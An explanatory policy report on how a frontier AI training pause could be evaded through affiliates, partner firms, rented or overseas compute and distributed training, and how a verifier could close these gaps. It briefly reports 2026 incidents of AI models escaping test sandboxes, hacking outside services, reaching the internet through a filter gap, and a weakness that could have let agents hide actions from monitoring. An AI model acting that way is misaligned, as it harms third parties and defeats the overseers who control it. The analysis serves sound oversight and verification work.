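# Evading a frontier AI pause through affiliates, partners, overseas clusters and distributed training

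## What a pause has to cover, and four ways training could continue elsewhere

A frontier AI pause is a commitment or legal duty to stop training or scaling the most capable AI models for a time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company bound by the pause is the pausing developer. The verifier checks whether it complies, and could be an auditor, a regulator, another state or an international body.

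OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, after their models accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. Those pauses were voluntary and mostly short. A longer or compulsory pause would face a problem that these barely raised, which is that training can run in any building with enough chips and electricity. The developer's own data centres could stand idle while training continued at a sister company, in a rented data centre or on a campus on another continent. So a verifier has to know exactly what the developer promised to stop and how to detect it if it continued elsewhere.

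A developer can stop pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or inference while continuing the others, so what a pause covers depends partly on which of these the developer promised to stop. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and other data. In RL, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Inference is running a model to answer a question or carry out a task, without changing the model.

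### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to RL on the company's latest models "intended for deployment". The largest planned frontier RL run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

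OpenAI's second pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filter and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as reported in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described this as a decision to halt development and said the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

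Development may not have halted completely. If "with tool-use" applies to all three nouns, ordinary pretraining, in which the model uses no tools, never had to stop. OpenAI's restart notice, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, mentions RL training and internal inference, which resumed on 1 October, but does not mention pretraining. This is consistent with the narrow reading but does not prove it. The August wording has a similar gap, because a model that OpenAI trained purely for research was not "intended for deployment". The model that got onto the internet in September was a research model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

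Anthropic's pause was narrower still. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company disclosed that it had paused its "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks on unreleased models. An RL environment is a set of tasks plus the software in which the model attempts them. Most RL had resumed by that date, but some environments were still awaiting human review, and others a new version of a monitoring tool. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

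Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Going by the dates in Anthropic's own post, some of its RL was probably on hold then, but outsiders did not know. If outsiders can miss a real pause for weeks, a verifier could also take weeks to notice that a lab has not paused.

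OpenAI was training again as of late October, and Anthropic had resumed most of its RL by the end of August. These dates do not establish either company's training status in December 2026.

OpenAI (2026) had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its account of the July attack, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved. Anthropic planned a METR review of its own incidents. But investigating why a model broke into a server does not confirm that a training run has stopped, and neither company's August post names an outsider who confirmed a halt in training. The White House knew of one delay, which concerned a model's release, because OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration", an official told Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

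Outside checking was limited even for security fixes. METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two reviewers had not verified the patches. This might change, because both companies pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside them.

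The August announcements do not cover affiliates (companies a developer controls), partner firms that train their own models, or rented compute. OpenAI's post mentions none of these. Anthropic's post discusses partners at length, but only as organisations that test its models or get early access to them.

Both companies were repairing their own sandboxes and monitors, not trying to write a verifiable pause, and a developer worried about its own security gains nothing by moving the risky run somewhere less secure. Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed, from pacing across the whole field, which needs coordination between companies and government and should be "legible and verifiable". The motives change once the pause is long or somebody else imposes it. A developer that thinks the pause is a mistake, and whose rivals are still training, has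 a reason to want the work to continue in secret. Both companies were also under commercial pressure, as they were preparing in August to sell shares to the public. Axios noted that Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them, and withdrew that promise in February.

### How much computing a frontier run takes

Whether anyone could hide a training run depends first on its size, which is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Developers train large models on clusters, which are groups of AI chips wired together closely enough to work on one model.

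The usual yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022. Developers have since bought faster chips, so analysts convert: a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can in principle do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Real runs get a good deal less than that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% is a reasonable working figure. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, one day of training then comes to

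1,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

A round number for a frontier-scale run is 10^26 FLOP. At 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per day, the 1,000 chips would need roughly 2,900 days, or about eight years. The same run would take a little over three months with 30,000 chips and about a month with 100,000.

The scale of frontier training helps a verifier, up to a point. A hidden 10^26 FLOP run needs tens of thousands of chips for months, along with enough power and cooling to run them, and someone has to buy or rent all of it.

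A limit on the size of training runs guards better against secret pretraining than against secret RL, which is the stage that the 2026 announcements named. A pausing developer already has strong pretrained models and may want to continue RL on them. How much computing that takes depends on how far the developer wants to push. In a month, 1,000 H100s do about 10^24 FLOP, which is only 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run but may still be enough for useful RL. A better training method would also get more out of the same amount of computing.

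### Correct declarations and complete ones

Suppose a pause does come with a verifier, and the developer hands over a list of its sites, its chips and what each cluster is doing. The list can contain a false entry, such as a cluster described as serving customers that is actually training a model. It can also leave out a site, even if every entry is true.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, asks whether what a state has declared is true (correctness) and whether the state has declared everything it should have (completeness). Until 1991, its inspectors concentrated on declared material and plants. Completeness gained its present weight because, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large weapons programme that Iraq had never declared, part of it at a research centre they had been visiting all along.

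It is tempting to think that a very thorough check of the declared sites must at least count for something on completeness. By itself it doesn't. Imagine a developer with ten declared sites, and a verifier who thinks there is a one in ten chance of an eleventh, where 30,000 H100s are training under some other company's name. Inspectors go to all ten declared sites, open every rack, read every log and find that all training has stopped. They would find exactly this if there were no eleventh site. They would also find exactly this if there were one. In Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, the clean result has probability 1 in both cases:

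P(hidden site | clean result) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

The chance is still one in ten. Better instruments at the ten sites would not change it, because the uncertainty is about an eleventh site. That site could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 98 days.

Real inspections do somewhat better than this, because declared sites contain clues about other places. Delivery records may list more chips than the racks hold. If the developer moved 30,000 chips out of a declared building, comparing a new count with last quarter's inventory would show that they were missing. Engineers with nothing to do at a declared site may be working at another one. But a verifier who follows such clues is already checking whether the declarations are complete, and the clues only help if the hidden activity once involved a declared site. If another company bought the chips and installed them in another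 country, nothing would be missing from the developer's inventory.

The pauses of 2026 did not begin to meet this standard. The August posts list no sites, clusters or runs, so an outsider could not check a list for correctness, let alone completeness. The companies were also free to interpret the words that set the pauses' scope ("most capable", "higher-risk", "defined broadly"). None of this is evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained anything in secret.

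### The four routes

Training could continue out of the verifier's sight, or outside the terms of the promise, in four main ways.

- **Controlled or allied companies.** The developer stops, and an affiliate carries on: a company that it controls, that controls it, or that has the same owner. A looser version is a partner firm that trains its own model with the developer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its methods. Here the promise itself may be the weak point, if it binds only the company that signed it.

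- **Rented compute.** The developer, or a front company acting for it, rents chips from a cloud provider under another name. The provider's data centre may be perfectly well known to the verifier, who still cannot tell whose model is training there.

- **Clusters abroad.** The work moves to a country where the verifier has no right to enter or to demand records. Satellite pictures may show the building, but they don't show what the chips inside are computing.

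- **Distributed training.** The developer spreads one run over many sites, each of them perhaps too small to need reporting. Low-communication methods, which let separate groups of chips work alone for long stretches, make it easier to place those sites far apart.

A developer could also combine these methods. If a foreign subsidiary rents chips through a reseller, the ownership records are in one country, the customer records are with a company that may never have heard of the developer, and the chips are in a third place whose location neither set of records has to include.

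## Which companies the pause binds: subsidiaries, affiliates and control

A developer may be able to evade the pause openly by moving the training to a company it owns. Each company is a separate legal person, so a promise that only the developer signs does not bind its subsidiaries, even those it owns outright. The promise does bind the developer's branch offices, because they are part of the same company.

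A pause therefore needs a test for when two companies count as one. The test could depend on who owns at least half of a company, which company is at the top of the ownership chain (the ultimate parent), whether one person controls both companies, or who runs a company in practice, regardless of who its registered shareholders are. All four tests already exist in law, although nobody wrote them for a pause.

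### Majority ownership

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. For years a listing covered only the named body and anything not "legally distinct" from it, such as a branch in the same country. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary, which could buy freely until BIS listed it too. BIS gave this as a reason for changing the test in its 2025 rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, published in the Federal Register.

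The new test, usually called the affiliates rule or the 50% rule, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies own a combined 50% or more, directly or indirectly. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%. Their stakes total 50%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D as well.

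The rule doesn't multiply the stakes down the chain. A and B together have only a 25% economic interest in D (0.5 × 0.5). They would have only 12.5% of a company half-owned by D, and the rule would still cover it. But if any stake in the chain is only 49%, the rule doesn't cover that company or those below it, unless another listed owner makes up the difference.

The lists name over 3,000 entities, and Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) puts the likely number well into the tens of thousands once affiliates count. No published list covers them all. BIS leaves sellers to trace their customers' owners, and a seller is liable for a prohibited shipment even if it did not know who the owners were. If a seller knows that a listed company has a stake in a customer but not how large the stake is, it must find out, get a licence or find an exception before it ships.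 A pause could similarly treat a company of uncertain ownership as part of the developer's group until the developer shows otherwise, because the developer can find out who owns the company much more easily than the verifier can.

BIS confirmed in published answers to exporters that its Affiliates Rule does not cover a company that listed parties control but own less than half of, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. A large minority stake or a shared set of directors is only a warning sign that calls for more checks.

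The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and a Federal Register (2025) notice suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reported that BIS extended the suspension in November 2026, again to match the truce. Until the suspension ends, the old "legally distinct" standard applies, which Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes as covering listed entities and their branches. The 50% rule then returns unless BIS acts again, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that it will remain a negotiating tool either way. A pause that had borrowed this test by reference instead of writing it out would have covered no subsidiaries throughout 2026.

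### Ultimate parent, and the Singapore subsidiaries

BIS applies a different test to advanced AI chips. An exporter needs a licence to send them to any company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, regardless of the buyer's own address.

This requirement dates from 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of chip controls, moved it into another part of the regulations. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reaffirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS used the same test again in November 2026, in a new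 rule on access to chips over a network.

The guidance has two weaknesses that a pause should not copy. It sets no ownership percentage at which an owner becomes a parent, so it is unclear who the parent of a 50/50 venture is. It also lets "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using the chips they already have until further notice. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase. An exemption like this would severely undermine a pause, because an affiliate would train on the chips it already has.

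In July 2026 the Financial Times found a case that shows how much depends on which rule applies. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the newspaper that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court and calls it "arbitrary and capricious".

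OpenAI's and Google's sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies were lawful. The 1260H list restricts what the Defense Department may buy, not what American companies may sell, as the Atlantic Council explains. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that US rules restricted a few of the most advanced models but did not generally ban supplying AI software to Chinese companies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) reports that the rules limited access from inside China but did not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of listed companies. Bringing back the 50% rule would not by itself have changed this, because the 1260H list is not one of the three lists that the rule uses. The chip rules, however, treated the same subsidiaries as Chinese, and a seller would have needed a licence to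 supply them with advanced chips because their ultimate parents are headquartered in China.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it can monitor for misuse. In June it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). Google said that its services are available in Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and that geographical limits alone do not stop skilled actors.

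In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any company, wherever located, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. This threshold is slightly narrower than BIS's "50 percent or more", because a 50-50 joint venture meets BIS's threshold but not Anthropic's, although Anthropic's terms also refer more generally to control from such places.

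Anthropic has admitted that the ban is hard to enforce. An ownership test does not stop a customer who gives a false name, and Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts to use Claude. Alibaba has not commented on the allegation.

### Common control and control in fact

Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025) describes the 50% rule as a "downward" rule. Restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not up to its owners, so they cannot reach a sister company.

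A test of common control can cover sister companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law uses this definition to count revenue. Its stricter duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year, so a lab can't look small by keeping its revenue in a sister company. The law does not add up the affiliates' training compute or extend the developer's duties to them. An affiliate that trained its own model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have duties of its own, but the law would not treat that run as the developer's. A pause could borrow SB 53's definition, but it would have to apply it to training.

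SB 53 also leaves "control" undefined. US securities rules define it as the actual power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or in some other way. A shareholder with 30% may have that power if thousands of small investors hold the rest, and a company with no shares may have it through a management contract.

Control in fact is the hardest of these tests for an outsider to apply. Ownership is a percentage that somebody usually has to file. Power over management has to be inferred from shareholder agreements, board minutes and who approves the budget, and two honest lawyers could interpret the same papers differently. For a training cluster, a verifier might learn more from practical facts, such as who holds the administrator accounts and who can order a run to stop.

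### Four hard cases

These tests apply to a pause if the pausing developer takes the place of the listed company in the export rules, and every company that the test links to the developer is bound. The 49% joint venture has one other owner, which holds 51%. The developer wholly owns the foreign subsidiary, but the subsidiary has its own board. The sister company has the same owner as the developer. Former staff of the developer founded the new firm with money from the developer's investors.

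| Test | 49% joint venture | Foreign subsidiary | Sister company | New firm | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | No | Yes | No | No | Companies whose owner has no say in the work |
| Ultimate parent | No | Yes | Yes, if the owner is a company | No | Separately run businesses in one conglomerate |
| Common control | Only if the developer or its owner controls it | Yes | Yes | Only if the same investor controls both firms | Rivals that belong to the same state or fund |
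| Control in fact | Yes, if the developer runs it | Usually | Only if the owner really directs both | Only if the developer still directs it | Companies where the developer merely has strong vetoes |

A company that sets up a joint venture to avoid a 50% ownership limit will take a 49% stake. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower its threshold, but a 25% limit could be avoided in the same way with a 24% stake. Adding stakes together does help when several developers pause at once, because a 30% stake and a 20% stake held by two bound labs would reach the 50% limit.

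The 50% test can also be too strict on joint ventures, because it restricts the unlisted partner's share of the business along with the listed owner's. BIS at first softened this with a short-lived general licence for some ventures with partners from the US or cooperating countries (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). A control test suits joint ventures better, because a developer that supplies the model, the engineers and the managers effectively controls the venture even if it owns only 49% of the shares.

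A subsidiary's separate board makes little difference, because an owner can normally replace the board. However, the US government can require the foreign owner of a defence contractor to hand its votes to American proxy holders, so the owner keeps all the shares but cannot direct the classified work. A majority test would still treat that contractor as controlled by its owner. Such a mistake in an export rule can interrupt ordinary trade in many kinds of goods, but in a pause on frontier training it usually does very little harm, because a subsidiary that wasn't going to train a frontier model loses nothing when the pause forbids it. So a pause can cover more companies than an export rule. It should certainly not copy the 50% rule's limit to foreign companies, which would leave an American subsidiary free to train.

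If one individual directly owns two sister companies, they have no parent company, so an ultimate-parent test would not link them. The text therefore has to cover control by any "person", including the beneficial owner. Common control would then bind both firms. It would also bind two rival labs owned by the same government, so a promise from one to pause would stop the other. That may be unfair to the second lab, though it may also be what the verifier wants.

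None of the tests covers a firm founded by former staff unless someone still controls both the old company and the new one. The Atlantic Council found the same pattern in the spyware industry, where founders and staff routinely move to new companies once the old ones draw scrutiny. It recommends that AI export policy track key people as well as companies.

Shared investors and former employees would be a bad test of affiliation for a pause. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both companies, so a rule based on those ties could make OpenAI's pause binding on one of its main competitors. A developer could not easily use employment contracts to keep former staff from creating such a tie, because California law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave.

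ArentFox Schiff describe a narrower BIS rule, under which a seller may not deal with a company it has reason to know is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one, whatever the ownership figures. A pause could treat a new firm as part of the developer if it took over the developer's weights, unreleased code or chips, or trained models at the developer's direction. This would cover a developer continuing its work through a new firm without binding a real competitor. That competitor could still train a frontier model, and no definition of "affiliate" can prevent that without a duty on everyone who trains above a certain size.

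### Writing a promise that binds the group

The ultimate parent company should sign the pause, because a subsidiary cannot give orders to its owner. If only Google DeepMind signed, for example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, could still train elsewhere in the group. The parent can promise not to train and to stop every company it controls from training. If a subsidiary then trains anyway, the parent has broken its own promise and cannot defend itself by saying that a separate company did it.

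Having the subsidiaries sign as well is safer still, because it gives a verifier a direct claim on each subsidiary and its records. New companies would have to sign when the group creates or buys them. Where the parent has only a minority stake, it can promise to vote against frontier training, use any veto it has, and supply no weights, staff or chips for it.

The promise also needs to apply after a sale. Otherwise the parent could sell the cluster and the team to a friendly buyer and truthfully report that it no longer controls them. A successor clause would allow the sale only if the buyer also accepted the pause. National Law Review already advises exporters to check their customer contracts for statements about ownership, notice of any change of control, and a right to hold or cancel shipments. Chip sellers and cloud providers could use the same clauses to support a pause and give the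 verifier a second source on who owns whom.

A chart of the group, like any other declaration, can be incomplete. The verifier would want it to list every company above and below the developer, every minority stake in a business with AI chips, and any contract that gives the developer a say in someone else's training. The verifier would then have to compare the chart with company registers, tax filings and chip sellers' customer records. This is much less work than exporters must do under BIS's rule, since there are only a few frontier developers, but the verifier could still miss a stake held through a nominee.

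If the parent makes its promise in a contract with other labs, a government or an insurer, those parties can sue if it breaks the promise. Damages would be hard to prove, so the contract should fix a payment in advance and allow a court to order the training to stop. If the parent only announces a pause, nobody has a contract to sue on. A consumer regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission might act if the announcement was deceptive, and shareholders might sue if it misled them.

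California's SB 53 provides a firmer constraint. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. A developer that wrote a group-wide pause into its framework would arguably be in violation if an affiliate trained a model covered by the pause, although a company with billions in revenue could afford the fine.

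## Partner firms that train on shared models and methods

A company can have a copy of the pausing developer's best model without meeting any test of control. Cloud companies that sell access to a model often run it on their own servers, and some have bought the right to build on it. If the developer pauses and a partner continues training from the same model, neither company has necessarily broken a commitment.

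### What partners share

A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from which training can continue, is the most useful thing a partner can receive and one of the easiest to move. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

A partner may also get training code, data and staff. The data can include RL environments and their graders, which take a lot of work to build. Engineers who change jobs bring unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed. All of this makes training cheaper or better, but the partner still has to pay for an entire run unless it also gets a finished checkpoint, in which case it pays only for the compute it adds.

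Suppose a developer spent 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a model, and a partner extends the training by a tenth. The partner has to supply

0.1 × 5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the resulting model has 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP behind it. A cluster of 30,000 H100s, which does about 10^24 FLOP per day, would finish the extension in about seven weeks. Training the same model from nothing would take the cluster about a year and a half.

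If a pause banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and counted only new computing, the extension would use half of the allowance. If it also counted the original training, the total would be more than five times the limit. Existing rules differ on this. Under California's SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the partner in the example used a tenth.

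A pause should count the training that a model inherits from the model it was built on, but allow a small amount of new training so that a hospital, for example, can still adapt a large model to sort its letters. The allowance would have to be well below 10^24 FLOP, because that much compute may be enough for useful RL.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI terms

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and is its largest shareholder. Their earlier contract terms barred Microsoft from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own until 2030, according to The Decoder. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that let it pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

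The same terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods, and to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use or research, would end earlier, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The models on hold in a pause may be unreleased ones covered by the earlier end date, so Microsoft's surest starting point would be a model that OpenAI had already released.

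If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies described these thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today" but gave no number. "Size of systems" could refer to the number of chips in a cluster or the FLOP used in a training run. Thresholds that far above 2025 training runs would probably have let Microsoft extend the training of OpenAI's best model by a tenth.

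Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of "frontier research IP" beyond what Microsoft needs to sell its products. That should reduce the flow of new methods, but it does not take back anything Microsoft already has. Microsoft didn't mention the compute thresholds in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether they still apply.

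### Whether a pause by OpenAI would bind Microsoft

Nothing in the published terms would require Microsoft to stop training if OpenAI paused. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27%, is too small to meet a majority-ownership test, and OpenAI does not control Microsoft. Neither announcement mentions a pause, although the full contract is private and might mention one.

Microsoft was training a model while OpenAI was partly paused. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*, reports that Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days in August and September 2026. Any 38-day period within those two months includes 24 to 27 August, when OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. This was not evasion, because OpenAI had paused to fix its own security, and Microsoft had its own research programme and had not promised to pause.

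A limit of 10^26 FLOP might not have stopped Microsoft from training a model close to OpenAI's. If each GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the run took roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision, half that limit. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that the model was stronger than the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used a quarter of the computing. Ehsan notes that this comparison rests on private tests, but even if Suleyman exaggerated, the model may still have been close to OpenAI's.

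It is unclear how much OpenAI's technology contributed to MAI-Base-2. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* states that an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, was trained "from the ground up" and without distillation from other companies' models. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman said that Microsoft's comparisons drew on technical information it had about OpenAI's models. In November he added that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's private evaluation set and used the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into pieces for a model) as OpenAI. The shared tokenizer is weak evidence that OpenAI's technology contributed, since OpenAI has published several that anyone can use. None of this shows that Microsoft started from OpenAI's weights.

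A verifier could check whether a model was trained from scratch by looking at the log of the first training steps. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and at first predicts text no better than chance, whereas one that continues from a checkpoint predicts well from the first step. The verifier would still need to confirm that the log was genuine, for example by rerunning a short stretch of the training.

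### Distillation without consent

A rival can also learn from a developer's model without permission, through distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. OpenAI said it had blocked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and that some of those involved had ties to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. The article includes no reply from Zhipu.

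If the allegations are true, the American companies were victims and had good reason to find out who was responsible and report it, whereas both sides of a willing transfer may want to keep it secret. Unauthorised distillation is therefore a poor way for a developer to evade its own pause, though it helps rivals catch up while the developer is paused.

Distillation with consent is a bigger problem for a verifier, because a pausing developer could let a partner collect millions of answers through an ordinary customer account, and the records would look like normal sales. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RL. OpenAI and Anthropic paused this same stage in 2026. A pause that leaves inference running should forbid the developer from supplying outputs to train other frontier models and let the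 verifier see the records of the developer's largest customers.

### The end of the export classification for weights

In January 2025 the US AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many destinations, and their applications would have given BIS a record of who was sending which model to whom.

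BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and a new rule formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government therefore never really began to keep the record that the classification would have provided.

The new rule still affects some models through the chips that train or run them. It requires a licence when companies use remote access to large amounts of computing to train or supply models for entities in China and certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But if an American developer sent its weights to an Indian partner, the classification would no longer require a licence application. A transfer between two American companies inside the United States would not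 normally have counted as an export even under the old rule. Because licence applications would not document these transfers, the verifier of a pause would have to create its own record of them.

### Pause clauses, transfer logs and partners that join

The simplest remedy is a licence clause that, during a pause, lets the partner keep running the developer's model for customers but bars it from training the model further. The partner would have to impose the same condition on anyone it licensed in turn, because models can pass through several licensees. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft lets outside developers fine-tune the weights of its own MAI models and plans to license MAI-Base-2's weights to "trusted partners".

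OpenAI cannot add such a clause to Microsoft's existing licence without Microsoft's agreement, and the history of their "AGI clause", which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, suggests that Microsoft would resist. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the trigger changed from OpenAI's general definition of AGI to a reported test based on about $100 billion in profits, and then to a decision by an expert panel. By October 2025, Microsoft's rights extended to models developed after AGI. The April 2026 revision removed the clause, and a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

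A pause clause would reduce that certainty, so a partner would probably want something in return. The clause also needs a clearer trigger than "AGI". Written notice from the verifier would work better, because the two companies could not argue about whether it had arrived.

The developer and its partners should also log every transfer of weights, including the date, the recipient and the permitted use. Each entry could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that lets the verifier recognise an exact copy. A single training step changes the hash completely, so it can't identify a model that the partner has trained further. The verifier would have to identify such a model by comparing its weights with the original's, since the two tend to stay similar after light training. The verifier could also compare the sender's log with the recipient's, but this wouldn't reveal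 a transfer that both left out.

If a partner has already learned the methods and can train its own model, logs and licence clauses will not stop it. Microsoft appears to be such a partner, so it would itself have to join the pause.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of "perplexity" until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Such limits could cover both partners and rivals. For a partner that starts from a finished checkpoint, a perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on new computing, because the score reflects all the pretraining behind the model, whoever paid for it.

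But perplexity would miss much of what the 2026 pauses covered. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, because most of the progress between them came after pretraining. A partner could therefore greatly improve a shared model through RL without crossing the limit. The proposal also does not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Suleyman welcomed OpenAI's transparency and published a score for Microsoft's model, but his promise to keep sharing Microsoft's progress does not commit the company to stopping at a limit.

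### The antitrust objection

Microsoft and OpenAI sell competing models, so an agreement between them to stop improving those models could be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors make a bare agreement to limit output, courts usually condemn it without weighing its benefits. The practical worry behind the law is that established labs could use a pause to protect their lead and keep prices high.

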